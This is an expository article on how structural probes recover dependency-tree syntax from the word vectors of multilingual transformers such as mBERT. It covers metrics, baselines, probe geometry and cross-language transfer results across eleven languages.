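# Shared syntactic subspaces across languages in multilingual transformers

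## Parse trees, multilingual models and the structural probe

A multilingual language model is one neural network trained on text in many languages. It can learn to process dozens of languages, including some with very different sentence structures, without translations, dictionaries or rules of grammar. Such a model might represent each language's grammar separately, with English in one part of its internal representation and French in another. Or it might use a shared representation, so that the numbers that mark a noun as the subject of an English verb also mark the subject of a French one.

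A multilingual model could plausibly represent syntax separately for each language or share one representation across them. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) observed in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* that training could reasonably produce separate representations, which would keep languages from interfering with one another. Their experiments pointed towards sharing, since a simple tool fitted to recover sentence structure in one language often worked in another. The question also matters to linguists, many of whom hold that human languages share abstract structure. But nobody can inspect a bilingual speaker's brain finely enough to check whether both languages use the same mechanism. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes this point and investigates the question in four language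 models and fifteen languages.

### Word vectors and Multilingual BERT

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers called a word vector. It computes these vectors in successive stages, called layers, each of which recalculates every word's vector using the vectors of other words in the sentence. The same word therefore gets different vectors in different sentences. A vector of 768 numbers, for example, can be treated as a point in 768 dimensions, so researchers can speak of distances and directions between words.

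Google's Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, has 12 layers, about 110 million parameters and word vectors of 768 numbers. It was trained to fill in words blanked out of text. According to Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the text came from the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias, and no human had labelled any of it, so the training data included no parse trees.

mBERT is old and very small by the standards of 2026, but much of the evidence comes from it and its relatives. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and found that 62% of the results concerned just four models: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT.

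Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) uses an example to explain why a model that only fills in blanks would represent grammar. After "The chef who went to the store was out of food", a likely next sentence is about the chef stocking up on ingredients and returning to the restaurant. A sentence about the chef going on to the next store because there was no food to be found is much less likely, since the chef is out of food, not the store. The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", so a model will make better predictions if it connects "was" with "chef" rather than with the neighbouring "store".

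### Dependency trees and Universal Dependencies

Linguists represent such connections with a dependency tree. Every word except one, the root, depends on exactly one other word, its head, and each link has a label such as "subject" or "adjectival modifier". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the sentence about the chef, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

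Comparing languages requires trees drawn by the same rules. Otherwise a tool fitted on one language could fail on another merely because the annotators followed different conventions. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a community project that provides common rules, with one inventory of grammatical relations for all languages, and a collection of parsed texts, or treebanks. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) described treebanks for 90 languages. By November 2025 the collection had grown to 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The May 2026 release contains 2.3 million sentences (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*).

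### The structural probe

A parse tree is discrete and word vectors are continuous, so it is unclear what it would mean for the vectors to contain the tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed comparing the distances between words in the tree with the distances between their vectors. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, because two words are linked exactly when the distance between them is 1.

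Raw distances between word vectors will not do, since a vector also has to carry a word's meaning and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore multiply each vector by a matrix $B$ first. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors that some layer gives to the $i$-th and $j$-th words, the probe's predicted distance is

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 ,$$

the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after the multiplication. $B$ has one column for each number in a word vector (768 for mBERT) and $k$ rows, where the researcher chooses $k$. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest. The directions it keeps are the syntactic subspace. Where the model has split a word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of the pieces.

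Fitting the probe means choosing $B$ so that predicted distances come close to tree distances over a whole treebank:

$$\min_B \; \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl|\, d_{T^\ell}(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Bigr| .$$

The inner sum adds up the absolute errors over all pairs of words in sentence $\ell$, where $d_{T^\ell}$ is the distance between two words in that sentence's tree. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s^\ell|^2$, which is the number of ordered pairs, stops long sentences from dominating, since a forty-word sentence has a hundred times as many pairs as a four-word one. Training changes only $B$ and leaves the language model frozen, and the same $B$ is used for every sentence.

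One turns predicted distances back into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance. To find it, one sorts the word pairs from closest to farthest and links them in that order, skipping any pair that would close a loop, until every word is connected.

The loss covers all pairs of words, so the hypothesis is stricter than the claim that each word's vector reveals its head. The probe also depends less on debatable choices, such as whether the preposition or the noun heads a phrase like "in the garden", since either choice leaves most distances roughly the same. Because the loss depends only on distances, rotating the output of $B$ doesn't change it. Two probes with quite different matrix entries can therefore be equivalent in practice, so comparing languages means comparing the subspaces and distances rather than individual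 matrix entries.

### A worked sentence

In "The old dog slept", "slept" is the root, "dog" depends on it as its subject, and "The" and "old" both depend on "dog". So "dog" is one link from each of the other three words, and those three are two links from each other.

If "dog" is at the origin, "The" at (1, 0, 0), "old" at (0, 1, 0) and "slept" at (0, 0, 1), then the squared distance from "dog" to each of the other words is 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two of those other words is 1 + 1 = 2. All six squared distances equal the tree distances, so the loss is zero.

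This cannot work with plain distances, in any number of dimensions. "The" and "old" would each have to lie one unit from "dog" and two units from each other, so all three would lie on a straight line with "dog" in the middle. "Slept" would then have to lie directly opposite both "The" and "old", which is impossible. Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distance worked better in practice but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave this argument in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* and proved that any tree of $n$ words fits exactly into $n-1$ dimensions under squared distance. As in the example above, each link gets a unit step in a direction perpendicular to all the others, so a path of $m$ links has squared length $m$. Randomly chosen directions also work approximately, because they are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions.

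Real vectors only approximate this picture. In 2019, Coenen and colleagues applied a probe to BERT-large, an English model. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas the ideal is 1 for every relation.

The French sentence "Le chien noir dormait" ("The black dog was sleeping") has a tree of the same shape as the English one, although the adjective follows its noun. "Chien" is linked to "Le", "noir" and "dormait", so the same four points would represent the tree perfectly. The model could still keep the two languages in separate subspaces. If it lays out English trees along axes 1 to 3 and French trees along axes 4 to 6, each language has a perfect probe, but the English probe discards axes 4 to 6 and maps all four French words to a single point. If French trees also lie along axes 1 to 3, the English probe recovers them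 without having been fitted to French, even if French uses the three axes in a different order. The English probe's success on French would therefore show that the two languages share a subspace, but not whether they use the same direction within it for the same relation.

### Two scores

The table gives distances for the English sentence in the true tree, in a left-to-right chain that links each word to the next, and from a slightly faulty probe that places "slept" 1.5 units from "dog" instead of 1.

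| Pair | True tree | Chain | Faulty probe (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – old | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The – dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| old – dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog – slept | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| The – slept | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| old – slept | 2 | 2 | 3.25 |

UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains. The chain links "The" to "old", "old" to "dog" and "dog" to "slept". It contains two of the true tree's three links, so its UUAS is 67%. The French chain also scores 67% but misses a different link. It correctly links "chien" to both of its dependents but attaches the verb to "noir" instead of "chien". Linking adjacent words can therefore recover much of a short sentence's tree using only word order.

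The faulty probe has a UUAS of 100%. Three of its distances are off by 1.25, which gives a loss of 7.5/16, or about 0.47, because each pair counts in both directions. But "slept" is still closer to "dog" than to any other word, and the spanning tree is correct. Chi and colleagues warned that a perfect UUAS requires only that linked words be close and other words far apart, even if the longer distances are wrong. UUAS also ignores which word of a linked pair is the head and what relation holds between them. To find the direction of a link, Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix under which a vector's squared length approximates the word's depth in the tree; the deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent.

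The distance Spearman correlation (DSpr.) takes the longer paths into account. For each word, it compares two rankings of the other words, one by true distance and one by predicted distance. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For "The", the true distances to "old", "dog" and "slept" are 2, 1 and 2, while the chain's are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 0, although the chain has most of the links right. For "slept", the chain's correlation is 0.87. The faulty probe, despite its perfect UUAS, also gets 0.87 for "The", because it ranks "slept" as farther away than "old" when the two are equally far. In published figures, researchers average these correlations over sentences of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words, which excludes sentences as short as this one.

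DSpr. does not measure the absolute size of distances. Tripling every distance in a perfect prediction leaves both scores perfect but raises the loss from 0 to 2.25. DSpr. can also stay high when a few close neighbours have swapped places, the kind of error that produces wrong links. The best layer of a model can depend on which score is used. In Hewitt and Manning's 2019 results for BERT-large, layer 15 had the higher UUAS (82.5% against 81.7%) and layer 16 the higher DSpr. (0.87 against 0.86).

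### Baselines

A UUAS of 80% means little without knowing what a probe would score on vectors that contain no learned grammar. Chi and colleagues used two baselines for mBERT. The first is the left-to-right chain. The second is a probe fitted in the usual way to an untrained copy of the model. To make this copy, they kept the trained vectors for word pieces and positions but replaced the parameters of the layers that mix information between words with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

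The untrained copy is a fair baseline because it has the same architecture and vector size as the real model, and the probe has the same number of adjustable parameters and parsed sentences to learn from. Anything the probe can extract from the identity and position of the words, or learn from the treebank itself, it could also get when applied to the copy. The copy lacks the effect of training on the layers that combine words in context, so the gap between the two scores measures that effect. The gap does not show whether the effect is grammar or something correlated with it, such as word meaning.

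Across the eleven languages that Chi and colleagues studied in 2020, the chain averaged 47.9% UUAS and the untrained copy 52.9%. The chain did better in Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese, by more than nine points in Farsi. On DSpr., the untrained copy scored higher in all eleven languages. Because the stronger baseline varied by language, Chi and colleagues measured every improvement against the better of the two for each language, which prevents a weak baseline from making a probe look good.

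Hewitt and Manning had already found, for English in 2019, that an untrained network is a strong baseline. A chain reached 48.9% UUAS on their newspaper text, and a randomly initialised network reached 59.8%, though most of its trees were chains with small deviations. Vectors with no information about context or position reached only 26.8%, which shows that the probe cannot build trees from just any informative vectors. Trained models scored much higher. ELMo, an earlier recurrent network, reached 77.0%, BERT-base 79.8% and BERT-large 82.5%. Increasing the number of rows in $B$ beyond 64 or 128 did not improve the results further, so the tree information takes up a small part of the space.

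Later work has extended the English result beyond BERT. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, fitted structural probes to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered links far more accurately than the chain or the models' raw vectors did, though they favoured words that were close together. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used the same loss on five models and got a peak UUAS of 77.6% from GPT-2. This is high for a model whose vectors can draw only on the preceding words, because half of a tree's structure may depend on words that come later.

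### Reading out and using

A probe shows what information can be read out of a model, but not whether the model uses it. Hewitt explains in an essay that a probe cannot tell you whether a model has learned a property, only whether the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the mBERT experiments gives an analogy from vision. A complicated enough decoder could work out from the retina's signals whether a person is looking at a cat, but that would not mean the retina understands cats. Keeping the probe linear reduces this worry, because a linear map has little capacity to compute the property itself. The restriction also means that a failed probe rules out only the simple geometric arrangement it was built to find.

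Even a perfect linear read-out could pick up information that is present in the vectors but plays no part in the model's predictions. Chi and colleagues said that their methods could not support a causal claim, and researchers have been slow to test for causation since. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of the probing studies they coded for outcome recovered syntactic information, but 81% of the research they reviewed was purely observational. In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proved that models use the encoding that structural probes detect. Testing this requires changing a word vector along the directions the probe has found and checking whether the model's predictions change.

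## The syntactic subspace of a single language

The syntactic subspace is the row space of the probe matrix $B$, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. For mBERT, each row has 768 entries and defines a direction in the space of word vectors. Multiplying a word vector by $B$ takes its dot product with each row, and the $k$ results give the word's position along those directions. If two words differ only in directions perpendicular to every row, the probe maps them to the same point. The dimension of the subspace is the rank of $B$, which equals $k$ unless some rows are linear combinations of the others.

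Chi and colleagues wanted to study the projected vectors $Bh$ as well as the distances between them, so it is important to know which features of those vectors reflect the language model and which are artifacts of fitting $B$.

### What the data can fix

The probe's squared distance can be written out as

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=(h_i-h_j)^\top B^\top B\,(h_i-h_j),$$

so $B$ affects it only through the product $B^\top B$. Now let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix with $k$ rows and columns, that is, a rotation or reflection, for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replacing $B$ with $QB$ gives

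$$(QB)^\top (QB)=B^\top Q^\top Q B=B^\top B .$$

This is why rotating the probe's output leaves the loss unchanged. Conversely, two matrices of the same size that give the same distances between all vectors differ only by such a $Q$. A treebank can therefore determine at most $B^\top B$. A probe with 128 rows has 98,304 entries, and 8,128 of its degrees of freedom have no effect on its predictions.

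Suppose that word vectors had only three numbers and that fitting produced

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If two words differ by (1, 1, 5), their projected difference is (1, 2), and the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. The third coordinate, in which the words differ most, has no influence. Turning the output by 45 degrees gives

$$QB=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&0\\1&2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

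The projected difference is now (−1, 3) divided by $\sqrt2$, and its squared length is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, as before. Each row of $B$ uses a single coordinate, while each row of $QB$ combines two, but because the two matrices give the same distances, no parsed sentence could be evidence for one over the other.

It is therefore wrong to say, for example, that the fifth row of a probe encodes subjects. But the subspace does not depend on $Q$, and neither do the distances and angles between vectors projected by the same probe.

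### Directions and weights

The subspace contains less information than $B^\top B$. If the 2 in the example becomes a 1, the row space is still the same plane, but the squared distance between the two words falls from 5 to 2. A probe thus defines both a subspace and weights for the directions in it, so two languages could share the subspace but have different weights.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, separated directions from weights. They started from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as $B=UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $D$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. $U$ comes last in the multiplication, just as $Q$ did, so it cancels out of the distance. What remains is

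$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=\sum_r d_r^2\,\bigl(v_r^\top(h_i-h_j)\bigr)^2 .$$

The matrix $V^\top$ rotates the space of word vectors so that its new axes are the directions $v_r$. The scaling vector of diagonal entries $d_r$ then stretches or shrinks each axis. The syntactic subspace is spanned by the axes for which $d_r$ is not zero.

These axes are less arbitrary than the rows of $B$, because $B^\top B$ determines them, except that axes with equal weights can rotate among themselves. But they are the directions that the probe stretches most or least, which need not match any grammatical category. Limisiewicz and Mareček read a large weight as a sign that a direction is relevant to syntax, but a large weight can also compensate for a small spread. If linked words differ by only 0.1 along some direction, it takes a weight of 10 to turn that difference into a step of length 1.

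Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) fitted $V$ and the scaling vector directly to the 1,024-dimensional word vectors of English BERT-large, with a penalty that kept $V$ close to orthogonal. This probe reached a DSpr. of .842, practically the same as the ordinary probe's .843. It was also slightly worse at memorising randomly generated trees (.220 against .242), which is an advantage in a probe. Using the scaling vector without the rotation lowered the correlation to .513. The syntactic directions in BERT-large therefore do not line up with individual coordinates.

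Limisiewicz and Mareček did not fix the rank in advance, but most of the weights shrank to nearly zero during training. The 189 dimensions that remained gave the same correlation as the full set. An additional penalty on the weights reduced the number further, with correlations of .835 for 76 dimensions, .784 for 21 and .746 for 14. The size of the subspace therefore depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Representing a word's depth in the tree takes far fewer dimensions than representing the distances between words. A single direction ranked words by depth with a correlation of .822.

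*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the full space is unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe to 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They limited the ordinary probe to 256 dimensions and gave the orthogonal one as many as the model had. The two probes' scores correlated well across models, and they concluded that the extra dimensions were probably superfluous.

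The decomposition also allows new comparisons between languages, because one can fit a separate rotation for each language while keeping a single scaling vector for all of them, as Limisiewicz and Mareček proposed.

### Eleven languages in mBERT

In 2020, Chi and colleagues checked whether each language had a syntactic subspace in mBERT before asking whether languages share one. They fitted a separate probe for each of eleven languages, using one UD treebank per language, and tested each probe on its own language. They repeated this for all 12 layers of mBERT and for different limits on the rank. They chose only languages that had a large treebank and were in mBERT's training data, and they acknowledged that the sample does not represent the world's languages.

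The table gives their results, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Language | Stronger baseline (UUAS) | Probe (UUAS) | Gain | Probe (DSpr.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.3 | 83.7 | 26.4 | .845 |
| German | 55.2 | 83.4 | 28.1 | .846 |
| French | 61.2 | 81.3 | 20.1 | .864 |
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 22.6 | .817 |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 79.4 | 24.1 | .859 |
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 24.1 | .798 |
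| Finnish | 54.9 | 76.3 | 21.4 | .812 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 74.4 | 19.1 | .807 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 15.7 | .822 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 70.7 | 18.0 | .813 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 22.1 | .777 |
| Average | 54.9 | 76.8 | 22.0 | .824 |

The probes averaged 76.8% UUAS, a mean gain of 22.0 points over the stronger baseline, and the gain was at least 15 points in every language. The mean gain on DSpr. was .175.

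A low score does not necessarily mean that training added little. Chinese has the lowest UUAS, but its baselines are also low, and its gain is average. Arabic gains the least, partly because a simple chain already finds 57.1% of its links. The five languages that Chi and colleagues class as Western European (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) average 81.6% UUAS, compared with 72.9% for the other six, but their average gain is only about 4 points larger. On DSpr., the other six gain slightly more (.181 against .168). The table is therefore weak evidence that mBERT represents the syntax of Western European languages better, especially as treebank size and the way mBERT splits words can also affect the scores.

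Small differences in rank mean even less. When Chi and colleagues ran each setting three times for their transfer experiments, French scored 84.0% instead of 81.3%, which would rank it first. The scores for the other ten languages changed by at most 0.6 points.

The English result of 80.1% is close to the 79.8% that Hewitt and Manning obtained from BERT-base, an English model of similar size. The treebanks differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but training on 103 other languages does not seem to have made mBERT much worse at representing English syntax.

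### Layers and rank

In every language, the probe worked best on layer 7 or 8 of mBERT's 12 layers. On the untrained copy, it scored about the same at every layer, so the peak must come from training rather than from depth alone.

Chi and colleagues found no further gains beyond about 64 to 128 dimensions, or 8% to 17% of the 768 available, as Hewitt and Manning had found in English. The plateau may have a partly geometric cause. An exact fit takes one dimension per link, so a 10-dimensional probe could not exactly represent a 50-word sentence, however well the model encoded its syntax. Where the plateau begins may therefore depend on sentence length as well as on the model.

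### Newer models

Later studies have found similar subspaces in other models, though not always at the same depth. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted probes of rank 64 at up to two points in each transformer block: after the attention step, which mixes information between words, and after the step that processes each word separately. In both BERT-base and GPT-2, the best point was just after the attention step of the eighth of 12 blocks, which falls between layers 7 and 8 in the usual numbering. It was after the same step in the fifteenth of 22 blocks for ModernBERT and the eighth of 28 for GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters.

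Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that accuracy usually peaks in the middle layers, and for most of their models in the first half. Before fitting, they subtracted each word's input vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning. Their results for T5 3B show why probing a single layer is risky. Most layers of this model, which has separate parts for reading and writing text, gave a low UUAS, but the best exceeded 70%. Diego-Simón and colleagues probed only one layer of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the sixteenth of 32, because earlier work had identified it as the best. Their probes were less accurate on deeply nested links, and when the head was ten links below the root, they did about as well as the raw word vectors.

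In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) studied the largest models. They fitted rank-64 probes to every layer of 13 decoders with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families. In all of them, accuracy rose from the input to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declined moderately towards the output. Peak UUAS ranged from 56% to 67% and peak DSpr. from .65 to .76.

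These peaks are well below mBERT's 80.1% and .817 for English, even though both studies used the English Web Treebank. One likely reason is that decoders cannot use the words that follow. But GPT-2, also a decoder, reached 77.6% on newspaper text, so the type of text and the details of fitting probably matter as well. The lower scores do not show that newer models encode less syntax.

Chen and Chin also found that distances in the subspace reflect distinctions missing from the trees used to fit it. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In each tree, the embedded subject ("him" or "he") is one link from the embedded verb. In most layers of all 13 models, the probe placed these two words closer together in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and farther apart in the "expect" question. The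 differences were typically about 0.1 to 0.3. Chen and Chin attribute them to clause boundaries that generative grammar recognises but UD trees do not record.

All four studies fitted their probes only to English, so they extend the single-language finding to larger and newer models but not to the other ten languages in the table.

### Why a subspace for each language is not yet a shared one

Chi and colleagues treated successful probing within each language as a prerequisite for a shared subspace. A shared subspace would have to recover trees in Farsi, for instance, so a probe trained on enough Farsi data should find that subspace or one that works at least as well.

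The reverse does not follow, because mBERT could give each language a private subspace. Its 768 dimensions have room for eleven perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions, which would take up 704. All 104 of mBERT's languages would not fit this way, but private subspaces do not have to be perpendicular. Since a sentence is usually in one language, the model could use the same direction for tree structure in French and for something unrelated in English. The scores in the table would look the same whether the subspaces were shared or private, because Chi and colleagues fitted and tested each of these probes on a single language.

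## Fitting a probe on one language and testing it on another

One can test whether two languages share a subspace in mBERT by fitting a probe on one language and applying it unchanged to the other. Chi and colleagues did this in 2020 for every ordered pair of their eleven languages. Inferring a shared subspace from their scores takes several steps, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

### From a score to a shared subspace

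For a source language $i$ and a target language $j$, the argument runs as follows:

1. A probe $B_i$, fitted on language $i$, recovers the trees of new sentences in $i$.
2. The same $B_i$, without any refitting, also predicts trees in $j$.
3. It does so better than word order or an untrained model would allow.
4. So at least some of the directions that carry tree distance in $i$ also carry it in $j$.

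A probe must work on the language it was trained on before its transfer to other languages can be informative. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained classifiers on the word vectors of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual decoder, to detect subject–verb agreement errors in seventeen languages. The classifiers for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance even on their own language, so a poor transfer score from Hindi is no evidence that the model represents Hindi differently. The probes of Chi and colleagues meet the requirement in all eleven languages, though by a wider margin in some than in others.

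For the test on the target language to be blind, researchers must not fit the probe on any target sentences or use target scores to choose the source language. The two treebanks must also follow the same annotation conventions.

The baseline is strict because the probe on the untrained copy was fitted on the target language's own treebank and could learn, for instance, which French words tend to go together. A transferred probe was fitted without any trees from the target language. Beating the baseline is therefore good evidence of transfer, but failing to beat it doesn't mean that nothing transferred. A probe fitted on the untrained copy in one language and tested in another would be a better-matched baseline, but Chi and colleagues do not report one.

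Two languages can share only some of their syntactic directions. Suppose that in "Le chien noir dormait", French uses the same axes as English for the links from "chien" to "Le" and "noir", but a private axis for the link between "chien" and "dormait". The English probe would discard the private axis and put "dormait" in the same position as "chien". It would still get the distances among "Le", "chien" and "noir" right, so its score would be intermediate. An intermediate score can also arise when two languages use the same directions with different weights. A high score could come from something that accompanies syntax, such as shared vocabulary.

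### One source, ten sources, all eleven

In 2020, Chi and colleagues tested each language with probes fitted on one other language, on all ten other languages, and on all eleven languages together. The table compares these with probes fitted on the target language alone. The gain is the improvement over the stronger baseline, and the share is that gain divided by the 22.0 points a within-language probe gains. The top row is the mean over all 110 cross-language pairs.

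| Probe fitted on | UUAS | Gain | Share of possible gain | DSpr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other language, average | 60.7 | 5.8 | 27% | .730 |
| One other language, best | 68.5 | 13.7 | 62% | .777 |
| All ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 | 70% | .786 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 | 87% | .804 |
| The target language | 76.8 | 22.0 | 100% | .824 |

The figure of 68.5 should be interpreted cautiously because Chi and colleagues picked the best source for each target after seeing the results. Someone without parsed Latvian sentences could not have known that Czech would be the best source for Latvian. A source picked at random recovers only about a quarter of the possible gain. English, which many researchers would pick by default, does better, averaging 65.6% on the other ten languages, or about half of the possible gain.

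The hold-one-out probe avoids the need to choose a source language, since it trains on every language except the target. It is the cleanest of the three tests. It recovers 70% of the possible gain on average, but this varies widely by language, from 86% in Latvian and 85% in Arabic to 51% in English and 32% in Chinese. Part of its advantage over a single source may come from training on ten treebanks instead of one. For Spanish, the extra languages didn't help, since French alone gave 75.8% and all ten together gave 75.5%.

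The joint probe has the highest score of the three but is the weakest evidence of sharing. Its training data include the target language, so it isn't a zero-shot test, and it could do well without any sharing. If English and French trees lie along separate axes, a joint probe can keep both sets and work for both languages, as long as neither language varies much along the other's axes. The joint probe does measure how much accuracy is lost by using one matrix for all the languages. On average, its UUAS is 2.7 points lower than that of eleven separate probes. Chinese drops by far the most, from 66.3% to 57.8%.

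In *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) repeated the comparison on the seventh layer of mBERT, using 4,000 sentences from each of nine treebanks, which controlled for differences in treebank size. Sharing one probe lowered the average DSpr. by only .015, from .828. The score did not fall for English or Finnish, and it fell most for Chinese (.039), Basque (.032) and Arabic (.027). Giving each language its own rotation removed the average loss.

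Limisiewicz and Mareček also ran a hold-one-out test in 2021, fitting probes on eight languages and testing them on the ninth. They counted a link as correct only if the probe also identified which word was the head. The probes got 70.8% of the links right in Slovene, 64.6% in Finnish, 58.8% in Basque, 57.5% in Arabic and 52.9% in Chinese. In all these languages except Finnish, they did better than earlier systems that put a full parser on top of mBERT. Chinese was again the hardest, and adding 1,000 parsed Chinese sentences to the shared probe's training data raised its score only to 57.2%.

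### The 110 pairs

The next table gives the UUAS for every pair of languages in the 2020 experiments, averaged over three runs. Rows are targets and columns are sources, both ordered from best to worst by the language's average score as a source. Italics mark scores below the target's stronger baseline, and the means leave out the within-language scores on the diagonal.

| Target | De | Fr | En | Cz | Es | Fi | Id | Lv | Fa | Zh | Ar | Baseline | Mean |
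|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83.5 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 58.7 | *52.0* | *49.3* | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| French | 73.0 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 74.3 | *55.9* | *60.9* | *55.1* | *56.9* | *49.6* | *50.8* | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| English | 65.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 61.2 | 63.9 | *55.3* | *54.5* | *54.0* | *50.8* | *50.5* | *47.2* | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Czech | 74.7 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 83.6 | 71.1 | 68.9 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 67.1 |
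| Spanish | 69.8 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 67.2 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 56.9 | *49.2* | *52.0* | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| Finnish | 68.4 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 66.0 | 76.5 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Indonesian | 67.4 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 57.5 | 61.0 | *54.6* | 57.1 | 55.2 | 62.3 |
| Latvian | 69.2 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 61.1 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 65.6 |
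| Farsi | 60.3 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 | *49.7* | *51.7* | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Chinese | 49.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 47.2 | *42.7* | 65.7 | *41.2* | 44.2 | 46.9 |
| Arabic | 66.6 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 60.1 | 64.0 | *53.4* | 72.7 | 57.1 | 64.0 |
| Mean as source | 66.4 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 53.7 | 51.9 | | |

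Chi and colleagues concluded that the subspaces are transferable across all of the languages they examined. This is true in the sense that every target language has at least one source language that beats its baseline, but 22 of the 110 pairs fall short. That count is slightly uncertain because nine pairs lie within one point of the baseline, three below it and six above.

All 50 pairs with Czech, German, English, Spanish or French as the source beat the baseline, and the best source for every target is one of these five. Probes fitted on Chinese fail to beat it on seven of their ten targets, the most of any source, and probes fitted on Arabic fail on six. English and French are the hardest targets, each with failures from the same six sources: Arabic, Farsi, Finnish, Indonesian, Latvian and Chinese. Of the 22 failures, 21 have Chinese or Arabic as the source, or English or French as the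 target. The exception is Farsi to Chinese.

The 110 scores are therefore not independent, since each language takes part in twenty of them. Rahbar gives an example of why this matters from an analysis of the seventeen languages in XGLM, where an effect of language distance had a p-value of 0.0006 when all 272 pairs were treated as independent, but 0.155 when the languages were the units. Eleven languages are a small sample for any general claim about which kinds of language transfer well.

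Many of the 22 failures are also only partial. In 16 of them, the transferred probe beats the left-to-right chain and loses only to the probe on the untrained copy, which had the advantage of being fitted on the target language's own treebank. These 16 include all twelve failures on English and French, the two languages with the highest baselines. Only six transferred probes do worse than linking each word to the next: those from Chinese to Arabic, Farsi and Indonesian, from Arabic to Farsi and Chinese, and from Farsi to Chinese.

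Chinese and Arabic may be poor sources partly because their probes are weaker to begin with. Chinese has the lowest within-language UUAS, and Arabic has the smallest gain over its baseline. Their results are also less stable. Scores for eight of the pairs varied by more than two points between runs, and in all eight the source was Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian or Chinese.

### Why distances transfer better than trees

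Transfer looks better when measured by DSpr. than by UUAS. Only 8 of the 110 pairs fall below the stronger baseline in DSpr., and all 8 involve Chinese. It is the source language when the target is Arabic, Czech, German, English, Spanish or French, and the target when the source is Arabic or Indonesian. The average pair recovers 47% of the possible gain in DSpr., against 27% in UUAS. For example, the probe fitted on Arabic gets a UUAS of 50.8% on French, more than ten points below the baseline, but its DSpr. of .731 is above the baseline's .710.

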